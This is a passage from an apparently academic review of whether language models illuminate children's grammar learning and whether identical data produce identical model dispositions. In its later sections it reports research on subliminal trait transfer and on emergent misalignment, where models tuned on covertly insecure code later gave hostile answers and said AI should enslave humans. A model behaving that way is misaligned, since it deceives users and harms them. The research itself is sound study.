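Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, think this concedes the central question. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words, yet they largely obey the grammar of their language. The three cite mathematical results on learning, including Gold's, which imply that no method can learn every computable pattern from every kind of data in a feasible time. A learner that succeeds with little data must therefore start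 with a narrower range of possibilities. They conclude that if small models ever succeed, it will be because of built-in biases, and suggest that these would be a form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the child's inborn knowledge of language. But the mathematics supports only the need for some bias, which need not be knowledge of grammar.

They also doubt the tests. BLiMP is a widely used collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Some pairs are supposed to check whether a verb agrees with its subject across intervening words. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of these the subject and the verb were next to each other. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the subject was always the first noun. A model could therefore get full marks on these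 pairs with the rule "agree with the first noun". Like "move the first auxiliary", that rule is wrong for English. Networks often learn such shortcuts. Some that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs were responding to the rulers and ink marks that doctors had put beside the tumours.

Even a model that behaved exactly like a speaker might work differently inside. Kodner and colleagues compare models to jets, which fly but don't explain how birds fly. Their best evidence comes from children's mistakes. Children learning English, German or Spanish often make irregular verbs regular, as in "feeled", in 5% to 10% of cases. They very rarely do the opposite, as in "wang" for "winged". Researchers have trained networks on past tenses since the 1980s, and the networks still don't show this asymmetry.

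The jet comparison is a stronger objection to treating a model as a theory of human language than to using models to show what is possible. A jet doesn't explain how birds fly, but it proves that something can fly without flapping. Similarly, a network could show that a rule can be learned from text, even if nobody understood how the network had learned it and children learned it another way.

Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, raised another objection to Piantadosi, that models estimate how likely a sentence is, while speakers also know whether it is grammatical. Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, give two examples. "John would like to eat a freshly made splat" is grammatical but unlikely. "The keys to the cabinet is" is ungrammatical, but people in a hurry often say it, and usually correct it when given time to think.

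Katzir also showed in 2023 that ChatGPT preferred some ungrammatical sentences to grammatical ones. These mistakes have become much rarer, and Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on each of their tests. Katzir had already said that such improvement wouldn't change his conclusion, since what matters is whether a model learns the same things as a person from a comparable amount of language.

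Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) make a weaker claim than Piantadosi, that language models can help us understand linguistic structure and how people process and learn language. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects all their arguments, saying that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from the models. If this is right, it is a reason not to treat a model as a description of how the mind works. Researchers can still use a model to measure how much a body of text reveals about grammar, which is the aim of most of the experiments.

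### What would count as a fair test

The Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II reportedly had children brought up without hearing any language, to find out whether they would speak Hebrew, Greek, Latin or the language of their parents. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, mention this experiment to explain that networks are useful because researchers can deprive them of any input they like.

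Warstadt and Bowman propose a way to test claims that learners need a certain advantage, such as an inborn bias or a kind of evidence, to acquire a piece of knowledge. They suggest training a model without that advantage and checking whether it still acquires the knowledge. For example, to find out whether learners must hear sentences with three nested clauses before they can judge them, one deletes all such sentences from the training text and tests whether the model detects a wrong verb in the innermost clause. If it does, that model didn't need them. To conclude that children don't need them either, one must also know that the model had no other substantial advantage over a child. So the model should learn from about as much language as a child hears, without the evidence in dispute, and its design should not already favour the right answer.

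Warstadt and Bowman think we learn more from a model's successes than from its failures. A model lacks many things a child has, such as sight, touch, tone of voice and people who respond to it. If it succeeds anyway, a child with the same biases and more to go on should be able to succeed too. If it fails, the missing advantages might be the reason. Kodner and colleagues say the reverse, that a failure proves that this model under these conditions is not a good model of a person, while a success may come from a shortcut. Both are right, because Warstadt and Bowman are asking what can be learned, and Kodner and colleagues are asking whether the model learns as we do. But shortcuts are a problem for both questions, since passing the test by a trick doesn't show that the rule is learnable.

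More kinds of input don't necessarily make a child's task easier, because the child must work out which ones matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gabe Dupre describes one attempt to use input other than text. Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on video and speech recorded by a camera that a child wore at intervals over about a year and a half. The network learned to match words such as "ball" to new pictures about as well as a much larger commercial system. This is impressive, but it concerns the names of things rather than grammar.

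It is hard to check whether a network's design already favours the right answer, and the evidence about grammar-like biases conflicts. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) found that several kinds of network had no preference for rules based on phrases. Kodner and colleagues report that Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained networks on a small set of examples that fitted both a phrase-based rule and a word-order rule. Networks with attention learned the phrase-based rule, and those without it learned the word-order rule. Because the examples were the same, the difference in design must have decided which rule the networks learned.

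Even if a language model succeeded in a perfectly fair test, that would be limited evidence about how children acquire language. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that people might be born with knowledge they could have learned, because already having it saves a child time.

### Questions learned from speech to children

In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural networks trained on speech to children would form yes/no questions by moving the main clause's auxiliary. The training data were 9.6 million words of transcribed speech to 52 American and Canadian children. The researchers trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs, an older design that reads words one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. Networks of the same design differed only in random seed. The networks did not learn to move the main clause's auxiliary.

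By Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, this result is hard to interpret, because the networks had fewer words than most children get by the time they master such questions, and had only the words. Yang and colleagues list later studies in which networks did better on questions after being trained to predict every next word instead of only turning statements into questions, trained for much longer, given text with richer syntax, or given information about meaning. Most of these successes used artificial sentences, so they don't show what a child could learn from its parents. But they do show that the objective and length of training affect which rule a network learns from its examples.

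### Who is John going to annoy?

Questions can also leave a gap. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "with" has no object after it because "who" supplies the missing person. Filling the gap makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday". Gaps are also impossible in certain places, which linguists call islands. English speakers reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", where the gap follows "seeing", although few have been told that it is wrong.

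Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) found that after "who" a neural language model assigns a higher probability to a gap later in the sentence, and that this effect is weaker inside an island. They concluded that a learner with no linguistic bias can acquire both patterns from text, so the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument does not hold for these rules.

Lan and colleagues replied that the test was too easy. They used sentences in which one gap makes another possible, such as "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". The gap after "to", which linguists call parasitic, is inside an island and is acceptable only because there is another gap after "annoy". If "you" fills that second gap, the sentence becomes ungrammatical. They also tested sentences joined by "and", where a gap in one half requires a gap in the other, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to hug soon".

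They tested seven models. The smallest had trained on the equivalent of ten months of a child's experience and the largest on the equivalent of more than 36,000 years. A model passed if it gave the right continuation ("soon") even a slightly higher probability than the wrong one ("you"). No model except GPT-3 passed on more than 18.1% of the sentences with parasitic gaps, or 30.1% of the ones with "and". GPT-3 passed on 40.9% and 71.6%, but it had trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of experience.

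Scores far below 50% suggest that something other than grammar was at work. Perhaps the models simply find "annoy you" more common than "annoy soon". Lan and colleagues therefore tried a more generous measure, which Wilcox and his colleagues had also used. Let

δ = surprisal of "you" − surprisal of "soon"

where a word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, as in pretraining. The larger δ is, the more the model leans towards a gap. The model now passes if δ is larger after "who", where the gap is right, than after "that", where it is wrong.

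For instance, suppose that after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy" a model gives "you" a probability of 0.08 and "soon" 0.02. The wrong word is more probable, and δ is about −1.4. After "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", the model gives "you" 0.10 and "soon" 0.001, so δ is about −4.6. It fails the first measure but passes the second, because "who" makes a gap, signalled by "soon", more likely relative to "you". Nearly all the models scored higher on the second measure, but only the two with the most training data scored convincingly. GPT-2, trained on the equivalent of ten lifetimes of language, stayed below 80%.

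A network may fail because the text contains too little evidence or because the network is a poor learner. To distinguish these explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 artificial examples, simpler in structure than the test sentences, to a corpus of about 90 million words from Wikipedia and retrained a transformer on it. On the generous measure, its score rose from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% for sentences with "and". On the strict measure, the scores rose only from 1.3% to 5.3% and from 13.7% to 35.8%, respectively. They tentatively conclude that the network could have learned the pattern and that ordinary text has too little evidence for it.

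The retraining is a clever but small test. Lan and his colleagues trained one network with one random seed, and the added sentences shared much of their wording with the test. They also point out that a better learner might find evidence in the original text that this network missed. Their case against Wilcox and his colleagues is stronger, since it depends only on the fact that the models do not know the rule.

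### BabyLM

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on only 10 or 100 million words. Entrants have varied the design of the network, the kind of text and the order in which the model reads it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupre calls the results preliminary and encouraging to both sides. The results show that a model can learn some kinds of grammar without the enormous datasets used to train commercial models.

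Other studies using similar amounts of text have also produced mixed results. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with one thing. Models trained on text with such phrases removed still learned to accept them, apparently from related phrases that remained. Warstadt and Bowman had called for this kind of test. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two kinds of island, though Yang and colleagues note that the test was stricter than usual.

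The upper limit of 100 million words is also generous. It is roughly what a child has heard by the age of ten, and Kodner and colleagues point out that English-speaking children use most major constructions by three or four, after hearing about a third as many words.

### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues designed PoSH-Bench to test several of the classic examples at once, using models trained on a child-sized amount of text with the direct evidence removed. It comes closer than any other test to meeting Warstadt and Bowman's conditions. It covers four constructions, divided into nine subcategories of 500 sentence pairs each.

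| Construction | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

We can often shorten "want to" to "wanna", but not in "Who do you want to laugh?", because we understand "who" as belonging between "want" and "to".

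The researchers collected training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of what a child hears by the age of five range from 6 to 60 million. In the sets of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the words come from various kinds of speech and the rest from simple written texts. A program then deleted sentences that directly show which rule is right. For question formation, it deleted questions with a relative clause attached to the subject, which made up 0.22% of all sentences. For binding, it deleted sentences in which "herself" or a similar word follows at least two nouns or pronouns, which made up 0.067%. It deleted nothing for islands and "wanna", because a program cannot pick out direct evidence for them. A check of 1,000 remaining candidate sentences each for questions and binding found no questions and six binding sentences that directly show the right rule.

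Yang and her colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. They trained three networks of each design at each size. They scored the pairs as BLiMP does, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows the transformers' average scores. They did not filter the set of 100 million words, because it exceeds what a young child hears. The last column is for GPT-2, a transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

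| Construction | 10 million words, filtered | 50 million, filtered | 100 million, unfiltered | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as above-chance generalisation from surprisingly little input, and say it challenges the claim that innate syntax is the only possible route. All four scores at 10 million words are significantly above 50%, but with thousands of test pairs even a tiny preference will be statistically significant. A model that knew the answer to 11% of the question pairs and guessed the rest would score about 55.7%. To match the binding score, it would need to know only about 6% of the pairs.

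The averages also hide large differences. At 10 million words, the transformers scored 93.7% on one kind of island and 37.4% on another, which is worse than guessing. On binding, they scored 61.0% when the pronoun had to match the nearer of two people, but 44.6% on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". In both binding tests the right answer matches the nearest noun, so even a high score would not prove that a model had grasped the structure of the sentence.

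The results for question formation, the standard example, are the worst for Piantadosi. The transformers' scores fell as the training text grew. The set of 100 million words contained 11.6 million sentences, so if 0.22% of them were direct evidence, the network saw about 25,000 deciding questions. Pullum and Scholz had asked why 750 would not be enough for a child, but 25,000 were not enough for these networks. Putting the deleted questions back into the smaller sets also made almost no difference. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, however, 200 extra sentences were enough to greatly improve a network's scores, perhaps because those sentences closely resembled the test. How often the evidence occurs seems to matter less than whether the learner can recognise it as evidence.

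The 5-gram model scored better than the transformers on question formation at every size, with 60.7% against 55.7% on the smallest set. It uses only the previous four words, so it can't connect "will" at the front of the question with "leave" at the end. It must have used another clue, such as how unlikely the sequence "see will leave" is. Some of the transformers' success above chance may have come from the same kind of clue, so that success is weak evidence that they had learned anything about phrases. The 5-gram model did much worse than the transformers on islands, and below chance on binding, so the transformers had learned something about grammar that it had not.

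The researchers also write that text for children produced better results on question formation than the same amount of Wikipedia text. But in their table of scores, both transformers and LSTMs did better after training on Wikipedia, at all four training sizes. Text for children did produce better results on "wanna", because only about one Wikipedia sentence in 9,000 contains the word. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored 25.6% on "wanna".

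Children improve quickly in the years when the networks stall. In the studies that Yang and colleagues compare, children's accuracy on binding rises from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at six. Their accuracy on questions rises from 38% before four years and seven months to 80% afterwards. These percentages are not comparable with the networks', because the children had to produce a question or act out a sentence, while the networks only had to choose between options. The younger children also failed in a different way from the networks, since none of the children in Crain and Nakayama's study moved the wrong auxiliary.

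### Adding a bias on purpose

If general learners need more data than children, perhaps a helpful bias would close the gap. Yang and colleagues tested three biases in transformers trained on 10 million words of filtered text. They trained one network briefly on strings of nested brackets before training it on English, to accustom it to structures inside structures. Another learned to direct its attention according to the grammatical links between words, as identified by a separate program. They made the third attend mainly to recent words at first and relaxed this over time, in imitation of a young child's limited memory. This follows the psychologist Elissa Newport's proposal that children learn grammar well partly because they take in less at once.

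These biases improved performance on general tests of grammar but did not help consistently on PoSH-Bench. The grammatical links helped with questions and binding but not islands, while the brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. The researchers conclude that learning as efficiently as a child does requires biases beyond the ones they tried. This is plausible, but each bias can be built in many ways, and they tried only one version of each, with one set of settings. They themselves suggest that several biases may have to work together.

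So these experiments give no evidence that what the networks lack is a bias about language. The network with grammatical links came closest to being given part of a grammar, and it still fell well short of a six-year-old. The experiments also don't show that a general bias is enough. They do show how much a learner's design matters, since networks of different designs, all trained to predict the next word in the same sentences, ended up preferring different sentences.

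### Impossible languages

Chomsky's objection that "anything goes" can also be tested experimentally. Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023) argue that linguistics has discovered impossible languages, which would work for communication but are not naturally learned by children. If language models learn these languages as easily as English, the models are a poor guide to human language, because a theory of human language should explain both what people can learn and what they can't.

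Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this and found that models do learn languages that follow known human rules better than ones that don't. Their impossible languages included one that reverses every sentence and another that moves the even-numbered words to the front. The first turns "The dog in the corner is hungry" into "hungry is corner the in dog the", and the second turns it into "dog the is the in corner hungry".

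This refutes the claim that networks will learn anything equally well, but it does not show that their learning biases match ours. A general tendency to look for connections between nearby words would make English easier to learn than a shuffled version, and many systems without any knowledge of grammar have that tendency. Linguists are interested in finer regularities. One of Katzir's examples is the rule about gaps in sentences joined by "and", which many languages have and none is known to reverse. Another is that no known language has a word like "every" or "most" that would make "gleeb boys smoke" mean that there are more boys than smokers, although that meaning is easy to express in other words. Katzir and his colleagues have proposed testing whether a network learns patterns that occur in the world's languages more easily than patterns that do not. They think current models can help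 with such questions, but so far only to a limited extent.

Nobody can raise a child on reversed English to see whether the child learns it, so linguists infer what people can't learn partly from patterns that no language has. But a pattern could also be missing for other reasons, such as being hard to say or understand.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dupre points out that defenders of language models have two conflicting aims. To refute the claim that children need an inborn bias towards human languages, they need a model without such a bias. But they also want to use models as evidence about human language, and for that they need a model that learns human languages more easily than impossible ones. The more clearly Kallini and her colleagues show that a model does this, the easier it is for a nativist to say that its designers gave it what children are born with.

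If the preference for human languages comes from something general, such as a tendency to compress information, then a model could have it without inborn grammar, and so could a child. But someone has to show that the preference has such a source, which is a stronger claim than that models write good English.

### What a speaker knows

Dupre also argues that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about what people know, so matching what they say is not enough to refute it. Linguists distinguish a speaker's competence, or knowledge of the language, from their performance, which is what they actually say, including slips and hesitations. A network could sort grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones by a method that has nothing in common with ours. That would show that the text contains enough information to sort them, but not that it contains enough for a child to learn the rules people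 use. Kodner and colleagues give the example of two students with the same exam mark, one who understood the material and one who cheated.

Dupre doubts that networks acquire a grammar like ours. The text they learn from is shaped by grammar, memory, politeness, the writer's beliefs and what the writer wants from the reader. A network that compresses all this efficiently need not separate out the part that linguists call grammar. Linguists also choose between theories using evidence from other languages and child development, which plays no part in a network's training. He presents this as a reason for scepticism, not a proof, and says the question is empirical. Researchers have found patterns inside some models that resemble linguists' tree diagrams, and in some cases have altered such patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

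Piantadosi would reject the starting point, because he thinks speakers may not have the sharply separate rules that linguists attribute to them. On his view, knowledge of language may instead be a matter of degree, with grammar and meaning mixed together, as they are in a network. A child would then have less to learn, and how they learn it would not be a mystery. Dupre replies that anyone who says this still has to explain the facts that led linguists to propose the rules, such as the fact that people reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

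## Do the same data and objective always produce the same dispositions?

The transformers and LSTMs in PoSH-Bench were trained on the same sentences with the same objective, yet came to prefer different sentences. Some engineers who train much larger networks have formed the opposite impression. After almost a year at OpenAI training models that generate images, text or other material, James Betker reported in a blog post called *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that nearly all networks trained on one dataset converge to the same point, if they have enough weights and train for long enough. Large image generators of two different designs produced the same images, and so did a generator that builds a picture piece by piece and one that starts from noise and gradually removes it. He concluded that a model's behaviour comes from "your dataset, nothing else", and that a name like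 ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset and not to a set of weights.

This is the strong form of the claim about training, and it goes further in one respect, because the last two generators differ in objective as well as design. Betker relied on what he had noticed while training many models and gave no measurements. Others have since made bolder claims. Huh and colleagues (2024), cited by Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, expect all models to converge on the same internal representation of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

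### Why good predictors should agree

There is a mathematical reason to expect some convergence. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token in some context, and q the probabilities that a model assigns. The model's average error in that context is

average error = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the error that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only if they are the same. Suppose that after "I take my coffee with", 70% of writers put "milk" and 30% put "sugar". A model that gives those probabilities has an average error of 0.61, and one that gives 50% to each has 0.69. A model can reach the lowest error only by matching the true probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that language models that fitted the source of their text perfectly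 would therefore all be the same.

Real models fall short of this, and the objective hardly penalises some of the shortfall. Suppose a certain context turns up once in a million tokens, and one model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9 there while another gives it 0.1. Their errors on that word differ by about 2.2, but this adds only about 0.000002 to the difference between their average errors, too little for anyone comparing the models to notice. If the context never turns up in training, it adds nothing to the difference, and the two models are like learners guessing about a setting of the switches they haven't seen.

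### Fifty pretraining runs

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released the training text, the versions saved during training and the final weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, to bring the total to ten runs of each. Runs of the same size used the same design and text, but they started from different weights and shuffled the text into batches differently.

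Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, as Betker would expect. Only two of the fifty runs stood out. Both were of the largest size, and their error had jumped suddenly during training. Simple programs that read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the networks' internal signals also worked about equally well across seeds.

However, models with the same accuracy need not give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

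κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training κ was about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5%. Some of the disagreement must come from ignorance, since these models are small and do no better than guessing on the harder tests. Even so, the training text had not determined which questions a given model would get right.

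Fehlauer and colleagues compared five runs of each network size, each with a different random seed, and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each stage of training. At first every network gives all tokens about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 the runs become very similar, because they all learn how common each word is. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as each begins to use the context in its own way, although all of them keep getting better at predicting English. After that the larger networks slowly converge again, but the smallest end up about as far apart as they were before training. Convergence is strongest for frequent words and for function words like "the" and "she", and weakest for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words the finished models differ more than the untrained ones did.

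The trend with size supports Betker's claim, which was about models with enough weights and enough training. But 410 million weights is tiny by present standards, and few people can afford to pretrain a large model several times. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds for a model with three billion weights, to check whether a short first stage of training on artificial strings has a reliable effect. The effect had the same direction and about the same size each time. The experiments at that size already took about 1.07 trillion tokens, so the researchers ran most other configurations only once. Developers of the largest models face the same limit, and usually see only one sample from the distribution of models that the same data and objective could produce.

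### A hundred copies of BERT

Averages over ordinary text are weak evidence about new circumstances, where the strong form of the claim is most doubtful. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested the claim with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned one pretrained copy 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the judgment.

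On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to catch a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. When the subject and object were swapped like this, the models scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Some models had therefore fully adopted the shortcut, and even the best had only partly learned the proper distinction.

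The 100 models varied mainly on one of the test's six main categories and behaved fairly consistently on the other five. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models form two groups: those that use syntax, and those that rely on which words occur. The two groups lie in separate regions of low error, so they differ in more than degree. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a learner with weak biases is equally likely to end up in many such regions, and that a stronger inductive bias might make the training runs agree.

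Fine-tuning of recent models can be more stable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports three seeds for each of three language models and five kinds of fine-tuning, with fairly small differences between seeds in how far the models' answers agreed with Democratic positions. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning by reward adds some randomness because a model learns from answers it has sampled itself. Two runs may sample different answers and so receive different rewards. But these scores come from the kind of question that the training covered, and the BERTs also agreed on that kind.

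### When the luck comes earlier

McCoy and colleagues gave every run the same pretrained weights, so their study doesn't show how chance differences in pretraining affect a model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this in an artificial world made up of the positions of 5,175 cities. They pretrained small transformers on seven kinds of statement about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the coordinates, so they had to work out something like a map from the statements. They trained 278 models with the same design and data but varied the starting weights and the order of the examples.

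Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The 278 models had finished pretraining with errors within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of them hardly generalised. Pretraining error was a poor guide to which models would do well, as only two of the fifteen best were among the 27 with the lowest error. Fine-tuning the same model again with another seed usually made much less difference. Starting weights that did well with one order of examples did no better than others when the order changed, so Yang and Park could not identify starting weights that reliably did well.

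How well a model does on the mixed questions seems to depend on how good a map of the cities it happens to form. When Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates to the network throughout training, accuracy on these questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, it stayed at 17%. They also trained two poor models to give the same next-token probabilities as one of the best models on the pretraining text. The poor models' predictions became more like the best model's, but they still failed on the mixed questions after fine-tuning. When the researchers instead trained the poor models' internal signals for the text to resemble the best model's, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%.

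Two models can behave almost identically on everything like their training text and still have different dispositions, which show only when the models learn something further. This evidence comes from very small models in an artificial setting. Yang and Park repeated only one result in language models trained on ordinary text, using Pythia runs that differed in seed. In the 160-million-weight models, making a weak run's internal signals resemble a strong run's raised its score from 0.256 to 0.403 on questions that combine two facts, but only when they copied signals from the later layers.

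### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) also showed how much the result of training depends on the learner. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than before. They called this effect subliminal learning, and found it mainly when teacher and student had started from the same weights.

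Their explanation is that a small change in one part of a network's behaviour also slightly changes other parts, because the same weights serve many purposes. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, with its liking for owls equal to a and one of its number predictions equal to a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so the number prediction also becomes 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match that number prediction. The prediction depends equally on both weights, so training raises them equally until they add up to 1. This makes a = 0.5, so the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls from an example about a number. If the liking for owls depended on some third weight instead, the same example would leave it unchanged. Cloud and colleagues showed in theory that, under suitable conditions, a student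 with the teacher's starting weights moves towards the teacher whatever outputs it copies.

Data alone does not determine what a model learns. Training on the same list of numbers makes one network like owls and leaves another indifferent. Similarly, rats and quail learned to avoid different features of the same blue, sour water. Searching the training data for owls would not explain the first network's preference. A good explanation based on training data is still possible, but it has to include where the numbers came from and what the network's weights were before it was trained on them.

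A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a network's internal signals to push it towards a behaviour, such as talking about cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a closely aligned one. Undoing the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. They think transfer between models fails because each model represents a concept by a different direction. Vectors from OLMo made it harder to predict number sequences produced by Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

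*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the pretrained weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. The preference was strongest when the addition was of medium size, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. In the best case, the student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%.

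Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. They also used pairs of Pythia models and pairs of OLMo models to test what the teacher and student need to have in common. They counted a student as a clear success if it gave the teacher's favored animal a higher probability than did every comparison student, all of which had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

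| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
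| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs without shared starting weights. Sharing them helps a good deal in Pythia, but in OLMo sharing them without the text gives no advantage. In both families, using the same finished model as teacher and student matters far more than sharing any single ingredient. The medians exclude unsuccessful students, so the typical gain for unrelated pairs is even smaller.

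Part of the signal may also be a simple bias towards certain numbers, rather than a hidden code that works only on networks closely related to the teacher. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the teacher had begun its answers with it. The new numbers no longer depended on the prompt or on each other, yet they kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Anybody could measure this bias by counting, but it doesn't suggest owls to a human reader, and the strength of the preference it produced depended on the network.

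### Bad code and bad character

Training data with obvious content can also produce a disposition that few would have predicted. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chatbots on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards the chatbots gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. As mentioned earlier, the rate in this study depended heavily on when the researchers had chosen the questions.

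The same fine-tuning affected some models much more than others, with the strongest effects in GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, and a Qwen model specialised for code. The models differ in pretraining text, design, seed and earlier fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made some more susceptible. It does show that the code examples and the objective alone did not determine the outcome.

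Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to judge how surprising possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual one as highly surprising. The result is easier to explain in hindsight. In ordinary text, people who secretly put security holes in other people's software tend to have other bad intentions, so it may be easier for training to make a model that learned from such text generally malicious than malicious only about code. In the Anthropic experiment, documents that broke the link between cheating and general badness also stopped the wider misbehaviour, which supports this kind of explanation. The explanation relies on what the model had already learned in pretraining, which an investigator who read only the code examples wouldn't find.

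### Late buses and "I don't know"

Betley and colleagues called for a science that could predict such effects. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tried to make predictions with a theory about people, Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. It holds that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shape how a person reacts to events, what they notice, how they explain what happened and whether they try.

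Wu and colleagues chose three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable, incapable) and their opposites. For each belief, they generated about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of each of ten models on each set of reactions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights. Finally, the models answered a questionnaire, written by clinicians, about other matters, such as what the model would do in a situation or why something had happened. Each item had six possible replies, one for each belief.

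After training, the ten models chose the reply matching their trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Repeating the training with three seeds in four of the models gave similar results and changed the models' internal signals in nearly the same direction. Copies fine-tuned on neutral reactions to the same events did not show the increase. Training also made the models somewhat more likely to choose gloomy or cheerful replies in general, but replies matching the trained belief increased by more than this in all ten models. The exception among the beliefs was "unlovable", which made models choose "worthless" replies even more often than "unlovable" ones.

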